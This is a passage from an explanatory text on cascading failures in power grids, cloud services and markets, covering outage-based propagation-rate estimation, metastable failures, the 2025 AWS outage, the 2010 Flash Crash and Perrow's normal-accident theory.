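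UCTE names four root causes of the 2003 blackout: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, the instability during the separation and, possibly, poor tree trimming. The loss of telecommunications is not among them. AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003 Culminating in the Separation* (2004) describes a separate investigation by the Italian and French regulators, which covered events up to the separation. The regulators blamed the Swiss companies more heavily than UCTE did. They also disputed UCTE's finding that the grid had been N-1 secure, because they saw no evidence that Italy had agreed in advance to stop its pumps. In their conclusions, they did not blame a telecommunications failure either. The Swiss companies had refused to give them data, so their account of events in Switzerland relied largely on what UCTE and the Swiss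 authorities had published.

The collapse therefore resulted from a cascade in which lines overloaded and generators then disconnected as voltage and frequency fell. The connections between national grids illustrate the debate on coupling better than the communication network does. UCTE notes that countries built these connections to help one another in emergencies, but that cross-border trade had since pushed them close to their limits. In the model of Brummitt and colleagues, too, connections serve as a reserve but bring more load into the system.

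Dependence between power and communications did matter during the recovery. At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the control centre in Rome lost all its data from the Florence area and the area north of Rome because a telecommunications network was down. At 08:50, it also lost the data from Naples and Palermo, and did not have all of it back until 13:17. Staff had to go to substations and operate switches on site. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on how long it took to restore power, but that the second made coordination in the centre and south harder.

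Power stations also depended on the grid they supplied. Of 31 thermal units that tried to keep running on their own output, only eight succeeded, and many others needed outside electricity before they could restart. The Italian collapse was over within half an hour of the first fault, but it took about 13½ hours to restore power to all of the mainland and more than 18 to reach the last customers. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues leaves out this recovery because it ends when nodes stop failing. An assessor should therefore check whether each system can run without the other for as long as a full restart would take.

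## Estimating the spread of failures from outage records

Each model so far has needed an assumption about how one failure leads to the next, but an operator with several years of outage records can estimate the propagation rate without such an assumption. North American utilities log the start of every transmission line outage to the nearest minute, and the electrical engineer Ian Dobson and his colleagues have developed a method for estimating the rate from those times. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applied an early version to nine years of records from about 200 lines. Later studies mostly follow the method in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012).

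### From a list of times to a propagation rate

The method uses only automatic outages, not planned ones. A gap of an hour or more between two outages starts a new cascade, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, because automatic protection acts within a minute. The propagation rate, λ (lambda), is the number of outages after the first generation divided by the total number of outages, since even the last outage in a cascade could have caused another.

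Here is an invented record of one day with ten outages:

| Time | Lines that fail | Cascade | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| 09:12 | C | 1 | 1 |
| 09:57 | D | 1 | 2 |
| 13:20 | E | 2 | 0 |
| 18:05 | F | 3 | 0 |
| 18:20 | G, H | 3 | 1 |
| 18:45 | J | 3 | 2 |
| 22:10 | K | 4 | 0 |

Five outages (A, B, E, F and K) are initial and the other five came later, so λ is 5/10, or 0.5. The count has to include the two cascades that had only one outage each. Leaving them out would raise λ to 5/8 by ignoring two failures that did not spread.

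At this rate, the branching-process formula 1/(1 − λ) gives two failures in total for each initial one. This necessarily matches the record of ten outages, five of them initial, because the method calculates λ from those two numbers. Testing whether a branching process describes the grid requires comparing the full predicted and recorded distributions of cascade sizes.

The ratio is too low if a cascade takes down the entire system, because the last failures have nothing left to bring down. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) adjusts the estimate for such cases.

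### How the tail changes near a rate of one

If each failure directly causes a Poisson-distributed number of further failures with mean λ, the chance that a single failure grows into a cascade of *n* failures is (λ*n*)^(*n*−1) · exp(−λ*n*)/*n*!. For large *n*, this is roughly proportional to *n*^(−3/2) · exp(−*n*/*c*), where *c* = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ). The probability therefore falls as a power law for cascades much smaller than *c* and exponentially for those much larger.

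| λ | Average number of failures | Cutoff size *c* | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | about 9 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 | about 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 | about 7% |

As λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade size grows tenfold and the cutoff grows about a hundredfold. When λ reaches 1, the cutoff disappears. Small errors in λ therefore matter most near 1, where the danger is also greatest. If an assessor knows only that λ lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the average cascade could have from 7 to 20 failures.

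### What utility records show

The most thoroughly studied record comes from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), whose grid lies mainly in Washington and Oregon. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, analysed 10,942 automatic outages over 14 years. The grouping rule grouped them into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended with the first generation. The propagation rate was 0.28.

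To see how much of this was coincidence, they gave the same outages random times and repeated the calculation. The rate fell to 0.08.

| Generation | Outages in the real record | Outages per outage in the generation before | Outages with random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,911 | | 9,975 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.17 | 841 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.67 | 0 |

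Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, had found much the same in ten years of data from an unnamed North American utility. Its 8,864 outages formed 5,227 cascades. The rate was 0.29 overall and rose from 0.18 in the first step to about 0.75 in later ones. The two records may overlap, so they may not be independent evidence.

A second public record covers New York. Carrington, Dobson and Wang (2021), in *Transmission grid outage statistics extracted from a web page logging outages*, processed 9,600 automatic outages from 2008 to 2020 and found that the rate again rose from a low value as cascades progressed. (They report 6,687 cascades, exactly the figure for BPA, which looks like a copying error.)

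*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024), the newest analysis, extends the BPA record to 19 years but examines only connected groups of lines that fail within the same minute. In both the BPA and New York grids, 93% of these groups consisted of one line, and 1% to 2% had three or more. These percentages measure how well the protection equipment contains a fault in the first minute. The paper gives no new value for λ because it does not follow later outages.

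### How the grouping rule affects the estimate

In the invented record, line D failed 45 minutes after line C. If a 30-minute gap marked the start of a new cascade, D would count as an initial outage and λ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Real records are less sensitive to the choice of time limits. When Dobson and Carreras doubled both limits, the rates for each generation hardly changed. Cutting the gap from an hour to 30 minutes in the BPA record raised the number of cascades from 6,687 to 7,332, or about 10%.

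Studies also differ in how they define a generation. If one line fails at 10:00 and another at 10:01, the rule above puts both in the same generation, but the 2024 analysis would separate them. An assessor has to check these definitions before comparing two grids.

Location could help separate unrelated outages that occur close together in time. *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data based on overlapping times and locations* (2025), part of a search for better grouping rules, uses both. But a rule that counted only neighbouring lines would miss most of the spread. Dobson and colleagues found that, in the BPA record, the next generation was at a neighbouring line in 17% of cases and further away in 60%. In the remaining 23%, the same line failed again. The choice of whether to count these repeats also affects λ.

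### When a storm looks like a cascade

The grouping rule treats any outage within an hour of the previous one as part of the same cascade, even if a shared cause brought down both lines. If a storm had knocked out F, G, H and J in the invented record, and none of them had affected the others, all four would be initial failures, only C and D would be later ones, and λ would be 0.2.

Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, split the BPA cascades by recorded cause. The rate was 0.55 for cascades with at least one weather-coded outage and 0.13 for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since a long cascade has more chances to include a weather code. But storms also cause many separate failures. The average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise. At the storm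 rate, a storm over all 614 lines would bring an outage about every 1.8 hours. Even if no outage caused another, a second would follow within an hour about 43% of the time.

Dobson and colleagues therefore question whether the rate for bad weather measures spread through the network at all. The rate is still useful to control room operators, who have to deal with several outages in an hour whatever their cause. But someone deciding between trimming trees and adding capacity needs to know the cause, and the overall figure of 0.28 doesn't separate outages caused by weather from those that spread through the network.

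The same difficulty arises outside power grids. A Hawkes process is a model in which events arrive from outside at some rate and each event can trigger more. According to *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), its branching ratio equals the share of events triggered by earlier ones when the ratio is below one and the outside rate is constant. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) warns that the economic cycle can distort the ratio for bankruptcies. In a recession many firms fail close together, as power lines do in a storm. Anyone who estimates how errors spread among AI agents would likewise have to rule out a fault that all the agents share.

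### When the rate changes during a cascade

Large cascades are more common than one would expect from the average of 0.28. If the rate stayed at 0.28 throughout a cascade, only about one single-line failure in 5,500 would grow to more than ten outages. In the BPA record, about one cascade in 140 did. Some of these large cascades started with several lines at once, but that explains only part of the difference. The average is low because most outages occur in the first generation, where few lead to another.

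Dobson and Carreras let the rate rise from 0.18 to 0.75 over the first five steps. An initial outage then leads to an average of about 1.4 outages, counting itself, while one in the fourth generation or later leads to about 4. The resulting distribution closely matched the cascade sizes in the record. Because they had estimated the rates from that same record, the match does not show that the model can predict new cascades.

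The rise could mean that each outage weakens the grid, but combining storm and calm-weather cascades would also produce a rise. Suppose 101 storm cascades a year have a constant rate of 0.55 and 377 calm-weather cascades have a constant rate of 0.13, the figures for BPA's two groups. The combined rate would be 0.22 in the first step, 0.35 in the second and 0.48 in the third, because the calm-weather cascades die out sooner. The observed rates were 0.17, 0.37 and 0.55. This rough calculation cannot account for later rates above 0.55, but it shows that combining the groups could produce much of the rise. An assessor should estimate the rate separately for storms and calm weather before drawing conclusions.

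The later generations contain too few outages to estimate each one separately, so *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) pools them. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) uses the rise in propagation across generations differently. It found that the share of cascades with *k* generations in the BPA record was proportional to 1/*k*^*s*, with *s* about 3. At that value, about 17% of cascades reach a second generation, 38% of those reach a third and 52% of those reach a fourth. A lower *s* means more long cascades. It was 2.2 during storms and 3.1 otherwise, so the estimated share of cascades with ten or more generations was 3.7% in storms and 0.4% in other weather. For New York, Carrington and colleagues found an *s* of 3.17.

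### How many large events an estimate needs

Large cascades are rare, so even long records contain few of them. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that 11 occurrences are needed to estimate an event's probability within a factor of 2 with 95% confidence. For a blackout that happens once a decade, collecting that many would take about 110 years, and the grid would change greatly in that time.

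Fitting a formula to cascades of all sizes needs less data. Dobson estimates that 1,000 cascades are enough to find the share with ten or more generations to within a factor of 1.5. BPA records about 480 cascades a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about two years. The method assumes that large cascades follow the same formula as small ones.

Averages can also be misleading. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) found that, for one local distribution grid, a metric using the plain number of outages in large events would need more than 11 years of data to be reasonably accurate. Customer minutes without power had an even heavier tail, with an exponent of 0.83. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so a few extreme events would keep pushing the average up. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data*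 (2024) raises the same doubt about average costs.

### Two explanations for frequent large blackouts

Independent failures would almost never produce a large blackout, and they are an unlikely explanation for how many of the cascades began. In the BPA record, 8.4% of cascades began with two outages at almost the same moment, but at most 0.2% would have if failures were independent.

The sizes of whole blackouts also have a heavy tail. *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* (Dobson, 2019) plots blackouts in western North America from 1984 to 2006. Over much of the range, the chance of exceeding a given size falls about tenfold when the size grows tenfold. Dobson concludes that large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones. If the chance fell exactly tenfold and damage were proportional to size, each tenfold range of sizes would carry equal risk,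 so his conclusion requires damage to grow faster than size. This is plausible because a blackout that covers a whole region also cuts power to the neighbours who could have helped.

Benjamin Carreras, Dobson and David Newman attribute the heavy tail to self-organised criticality. As demand grows, the lines carry more load and blackouts become more frequent. Engineers respond by upgrading the lines involved, which lowers the risk until demand catches up. Together, growing demand and upgrades keep the grid close to its critical load, at which cascades of all sizes occur. Nobody has to choose this load, and a single upgrade moves the grid away from it only briefly.

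Their simulation of this process, OPA, calculates power flows over a simulated day with the direct-current approximation and lets overloaded lines fail with some probability. Over simulated years, it raises demand, adds generation and strengthens lines involved in blackouts.

Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a different explanation, highly optimised tolerance, in 1999. Designers with a limited budget protect a system mainly against the faults they expect, which leaves it vulnerable to unexpected ones. Suppose the damage from a fault is inversely proportional to the money spent on protection against it. Expected damage is then lowest when spending on each fault is proportional to the square root of its probability. A fault that is 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the money and does ten times the damage. Over many kinds of fault, this trade-off can also produce a power law,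 but the cause is careful design rather than closeness to a critical load.

### What the tests can and cannot distinguish

Carreras and colleagues reported in 2004 that the sizes of North American blackouts over 15 years had a heavy-tailed distribution and were moderately correlated over long periods. They found the same features in a sandpile model known to organise itself to a critical point. This similarity is consistent with their view that power grids do the same, but it does not rule out other explanations.

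OPA provides a more demanding test. On a 1,553-node model of the western grid, it closely reproduced the observed distributions of blackout sizes, line outages and generations, but it was less accurate on the propagation rate in later generations. It also produced too few failures close to the previous one, perhaps because it leaves out details of the protection equipment. A version with weather effects matched the propagation rate better, but the modellers had tuned one of its parameters to the observed cascade sizes.

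BPA's propagation rate was 0.28 overall and 0.36 at peak hours, below the rate near one that might be expected of a grid near its critical load. These rates do not rule out that the grid is near its critical load, since the OPA model broadly matched the observed average while running near its own critical points. The match with blackout sizes is not decisive evidence that the grid is near that load. Valdez and colleagues describe self-organised criticality in power grids as a conjecture, and whether an overload model produces a power law depends on how many lines it removes per round.

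The direct evidence that highly optimised tolerance explains blackouts is weaker. Carlson and Doyle's best-known comparisons of the theory with data concern forest fires and computer files. The Iberian blackout of 2025 fits their account, because automatic cuts in demand protected the grid against a shortage of power but could not stop a rise in voltage. However, almost any large accident seems afterwards to have exposed an unexpected weak point. A fairer test would be to list the faults a grid's designers had planned for and check whether other faults of similar initial size do more damage.

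Blackout sizes also may not follow a power law at all. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of one, because other distributions can look straight over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) proposed the stricter procedure that Broido and Clauset later used on network degrees. It treats a power law as plausible if the data fit it about as well as samples generated from the fitted law typically do. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the procedure to 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002. A power law was plausible for blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers, but only about 59 were that large. The procedure could not rule out a log-normal distribution, or even an exponential one.

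The alternative distributions differ most for blackouts larger than any on record, which are the ones an assessor would want to use them for. A cautious assessor would calculate the risk under at least two distributions and report both results. If the results differ widely, the record is not enough to estimate how likely an extreme event is.

### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones more frequent

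In 2003 Carreras, Vickie Lynch, Newman and Dobson used OPA to test ways of preventing blackouts. In one test, no line could fail until a minimum number were overloaded, as if operators could always handle a small problem. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent.

The likely reason is that OPA upgrades lines after they take part in a blackout. With fewer small blackouts, fewer lines get upgrades while demand continues to grow, so more of the grid is close to its limit when a disturbance exceeds what the operators can handle.

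So the effect depends on demand continuing to rise, on investment following blackouts rather than forecasts, and on the measure preventing small failures without adding capacity or stopping large ones. The researchers did not find it with every measure they tried. For instance, if an operator upgrades lines whenever they come close to overload, preventing a blackout does not necessarily delay the upgrade.

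In Dobson and Carreras's branching model, which lacks this slow feedback, lowering the propagation rate in any generation instead makes the largest cascades rarer, and lowering it in the earliest generations has the greatest effect. The results differ because this model keeps the grid and its propagation rates fixed, while the other result assumes a grid that changes over years in response to its failures.

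An operator cannot confirm the side effect from outage records alone, because they do not show how the grid would have developed without the measure. But the operator can watch for the condition that produces it, which is peak loads moving closer to line capacities while small outages become rarer. In that case, fewer incidents are not evidence that a large blackout has become less likely.

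## Retries, restarts and trading programs: cascades in automated systems

When a computer service fails, the programs that call it often try again, which increases the total load. A failed power line also shifts load to other lines, but the total stays about the same. Trading programs can add to a sell-off in a similar way, by selling because others have sold. These responses can take less than a second, so a cascade can be well under way before any operator notices.

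### How retries multiply

Suppose a shop's website calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database. The website and the two services each try a call up to three times. If the database stops answering, the stock service calls it three times for each request from the order service, which sends three requests for each of the website's three. One customer's click therefore leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a database that is already failing. In general, *n* layers that each make *r* attempts produce *r*^*n* calls.

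Retries add little load while most calls succeed. If each call fails independently with probability *q*, a click leads to (1 − *q*^27)/(1 − *q*) calls on average. That is about 2 when half of the calls fail and about 9 when 90% do, so retries add the most load when the database is least able to handle it.

Real systems have such layers too. In an example from ACM Queue, a file system called HDFS depends on a coordination service, which depends on DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Each has its own timeouts and retries. An engineer who allows three attempts in one layer may not know how many the other layers make.

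### Why a service can stay down after the fault is gone

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Callers wait two seconds for an answer and then try once more. A fault stops the service for five seconds. Requests arrive at 80 a second for the first two seconds and then at 160 a second, because callers retry each failed request once. When the fault ends, 640 requests are waiting.

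The service works through queued requests in order, so a new request waits more than six seconds. By then its caller has given up and sent it again, so the load stays at 160 requests a second and the queue grows by 60 a second. The service is working at full capacity, but every answer comes too late to be useful. Without retries, only 400 requests would have been waiting, and answers would have been on time again after ten seconds.

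The service stays down because it spends its time on requests that callers have abandoned. If it could discard those and complete 100 useful requests a second, it would soon catch up, since only 80 new ones arrive each second. An assessor therefore needs to know both a service's capacity and how much useful work it does when overloaded.

Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this lasting state metastable failure. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, restate the definition as a permanent overload in which the system does very little useful work. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload on its own. It is vulnerable if it can handle its load only as long as no such overload occurs. A trigger overloads a vulnerable system, and a sustaining effect,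 such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The example service is stable below 50 new requests a second, because it can handle even twice that number, and vulnerable between 50 and 100.

Huang and colleagues point out that vulnerability is a matter of degree, because the outcome also depends on the trigger's size and duration. If the fault had lasted only one second, 80 requests would have been waiting, and the service would have answered them all in time and recovered.

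Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more reliable, such as retries, or more efficient, such as a cache (a store of recent answers). Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Operators accept this risk because limiting the load to what the database could handle alone would leave most of the system's capacity unused.

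Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because such failures were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

### How often metastable failures occur

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for signs of metastable failure. They report 22 cases at 11 organisations in their abstract but list 21 in their table. The other is probably a case at Twitter that they describe from inside the company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had four cases each.

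| Feature | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Retries sustained the failure | more than 50% |
| Engineers recovered by shedding load, for instance by dropping requests | more than 55% |
| Engineers' errors or hidden bugs were among the triggers | about 45% |
| A sudden rise in load was among the triggers | about 35% |
| More than one trigger | 45% |

The incidents most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Some overloads came from a loss of capacity, with no rise in demand. At Twitter, garbage collection (the routine clearing of unused memory) sustained the failure by keeping capacity low.

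The survey cannot show how often vulnerable systems fail, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages. Those reports often lacked detail, and the researchers mark several cases as only plausible. The closest figure they give to a rate is for AWS, where metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

Bronson and colleagues left open how to make systems robust against metastable failures that nobody has seen yet. Two later papers propose ways to predict such failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system has metastable states. Both are workshop papers, and the first demonstrates its method on a simple example, so an assessor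 should still test the real system under overload.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

An outage at AWS, which rents out computing power and storage, lasted more than 14 hours. It disabled the messaging app Signal for several hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to the DNS record of its database service DynamoDB.

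One AWS program regularly drew up new plans for this record, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. The Enactors worked independently so that updates could continue if one failed. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's routine clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB without any addresses. No Enactor could install another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

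| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB loses its addresses |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the system that manages physical servers |
| 05:28 | That system works again, and a backlog of network settings begins to move |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic response that is removing working capacity |
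| 10:36 | Network settings reach new virtual machines at normal speed |
| 14:20 | The outage ends for most services |

The repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. Most of the remaining time was spent restoring EC2, which provides virtual machines, and the services that needed new ones. Virtual machines that were already running kept working. To start a new one, EC2 needs a current lease on a physical server, and the system that manages the leases relies on DynamoDB. The leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable.

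When DynamoDB returned, this system had to set up leases for a very large number of servers at once. Attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and doesn't use the word "metastable". But it fits the definition of metastable failure by Isaacs and colleagues, a congestive collapse that sustains itself, because it continued after the original fault was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several measures before restarts cleared the queues. Clearing the queue would also rescue the example service, because new requests would then get answers in time.

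Because of the delay, new virtual machines started before their network settings had arrived and failed the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines. The results alternated between failed and healthy, so machines repeatedly left and rejoined the service. This overloaded the checking system, which then removed more capacity, some of it healthy. As when generators disconnected in Spain in 2025, an automatic protection made conditions worse for the parts of the system still running.

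AWS gives no figures for the queues or retries, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the lease system was from recovering. AWS plans to add tests of this recovery to its existing large-scale tests. An assessor of any similar system should ask whether anyone has tried restarting it after all its leases, passwords or caches expired at once.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. The staff's account begins with a large sell order, placed when traders were already nervous.

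At 14:32 Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Selling them protected the company against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

At first, other traders bought the contracts, including high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but hold little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all such intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the whole order. They had to resell contracts, and each resale added to the trading volume that the fund's program used to set how fast it sold.

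To see how this could feed on itself, suppose traders resell each of the fund's contracts *m* times within the minute. Each contract then adds 1 + *m* trades to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *m*) more contracts in the next minute. This is a propagation rate. It is 0.54 with five resales and 1.08 with eleven, at which point the program's own sales are enough to keep its selling growing. (The numbers of resales are invented, and the real rate may have been well below one.)

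Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares or funds. By 14:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price beyond a fixed range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices then stabilised and began to rise. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, although we cannot know from a single episode what would have happened without it.

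Some shares and funds kept falling after the pause, partly because earlier losses had triggered small investors' stop orders. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 14:40. By 15:08 most prices had recovered.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that the report showed "no one culprit" for the crash. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the large sell order arrived.

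Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade during market hours on the day of the crash and the three days before. High-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that they caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently. Their normal behaviour may still have made it worse, because from second to second they tended to buy while prices rose and sell while prices fell, whereas traditional market makers did the opposite. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this study, so it does not independently support that account.

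Kirilenko and colleagues also summarise rival explanations. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately at available prices, so its program could hardly have pushed prices down by itself. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the fund's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. They suggest that trading programs may have stopped keeping the E-mini's price in line with that of another fund, which tracks the same index. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found that, in the hours before the crash, there were abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity", a measure of the risk that dealers are trading against better-informed people.

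These findings are easier to reconcile if the sell order triggered the crash in a market that was already vulnerable because it was thin. The regulators, Chilton, and Easley and colleagues all describe a market under strain beforehand. How much damage the order would have done in a calmer market remains uncertain, so a maximum safe order size can't be safely inferred from this crash.

### What automatic responses add to the models

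In Motter and Lai's model, a node's failure reroutes traffic, but failed attempts don't add to it. With retries, capacity has to cover the multiplied load. To be sure of recovering, the example service would need a capacity of at least 160 for a normal demand of 80, a tolerance of 100%. A database behind three layers that each make three attempts would need capacity for 27 times its normal load, so limiting retries is usually far cheaper than adding capacity.

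A system can also have separate limits for failing and for recovering. The example service overloads when demand exceeds 100 requests a second, even without a fault. Once it is in the metastable state, it recovers by itself only if demand falls below 50, so returning to the normal level of 80 is not enough. An assessor who simulates only the failure will miss the recovery limit.

Stop orders and health checks act as failure thresholds that people choose. In Watts's model, a node responds to its own neighbours, but all the stop orders for a share respond to the same price, so one sale can trigger orders from people who have never traded with each other. Gai and Kapadia's model of falling asset prices has the same feature. A health check differs because it can remove a part that still works, as it did at AWS. The assessor should therefore ask what each automatic check measures and how many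 parts one wrong reading could cause it to remove.

The faster a cascade spreads, the less people can do to stop it. In Ohio in 2003, the wider cascade began an hour after the first major line was lost. In the E-mini market, trading paused automatically only 13 minutes after the sell order began.

Speed also affects how propagation rates are estimated from records. Under Dobson's rule, a gap of an hour marks a new cascade and a gap of a minute marks a new generation. These gaps suit grid operators and protection relays. In a fast market, they would put a huge number of reactions into one generation. At AWS, where the lease system collapsed more than two and a half hours after the first fault, they could split one cascade into several. Anyone estimating a rate from software logs, including those of AI agents that trade, should choose gaps based on how fast the programs react and how long they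 wait before retrying.

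## Judging coupling and complexity: Perrow's normal accidents and its critics

In Ohio in 2003, the grid operators had about an hour to prevent the wider blackout, but they did not know what state their grid was in. Whether people can stop a cascade depends on how soon they understand it and how much time they have. The network models leave out both factors, but the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around them in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999).

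### Why Perrow considers some accidents unavoidable

Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which deal with most failures that happen one at a time. But two or more small failures can interact in a way that no designer foresaw. Perrow calls systems prone to such interactions "interactively complex". When these interactions happen, the operators see readings that make no sense, or that make sense only under a wrong explanation.

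If the process can be paused, operators have time to find out what is wrong. In a tightly coupled system it can't be paused, so the trouble spreads before they understand it, and their attempts to help may make it worse. Perrow calls the result a system accident or normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility of such accidents is inherent in the system's design, not that they are frequent.

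A rough calculation shows why combinations of failures matter. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and on average two are out of order at any moment. If parts fail independently, at least two are out of order about 59% of the time. There are about 500,000 possible pairs, far too many for engineers to test. Nearly all of them may be harmless, but new pairs keep failing together as the plant runs.

One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past the seal around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine. When a fire crew later opened a door, explosions drove them back. Three nearly empty gas cylinders stored behind the door had burst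 in the heat, but the crew concluded that the oil was still producing explosive gas.

Most accidents are instead what Perrow calls component failure accidents, in which a part fails and the consequences follow a path that people can understand, even if they cannot stop them. A dam burst is an example.

### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In that type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a second circuit, where water turns to steam and drives the turbine. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University, follows his account of the four failures in the accident.

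The accident began when about a cup of water leaked from a seal in the system that purifies the second circuit's water. This probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps, so the second circuit no longer removed heat from the first. Emergency pumps started automatically, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier and nobody had reopened. An operator checked that the pumps were running, but a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have revealed the closed valves. Nobody discovered them for eight minutes.

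The reactor shut down, but its radioactive fuel kept producing heat. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, as intended, but the valve then stuck open. The fourth failure was in the control room, where an indicator showed the valve as closed, although it registered only that the system had sent the signal to close. All four failures took effect within 13 seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons (about 120,000 litres) of cooling water.

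Another emergency system now injected water into the reactor, but the operators cut the flow back because the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam absorbs shocks, seemed to be filling with water. If it filled, a shock could break pipes, and they had been trained to prevent it from filling. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, which was losing its cooling. More than half of the core melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the accident could have been worse if someone who arrived about two hours into it had not seen what was wrong.

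A presidential commission put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead blamed the equipment design, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow agreed with the consultants, writing that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). His article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) contains good evidence for this view. After the accident, operators were told to keep the injection running. Doing so proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones.

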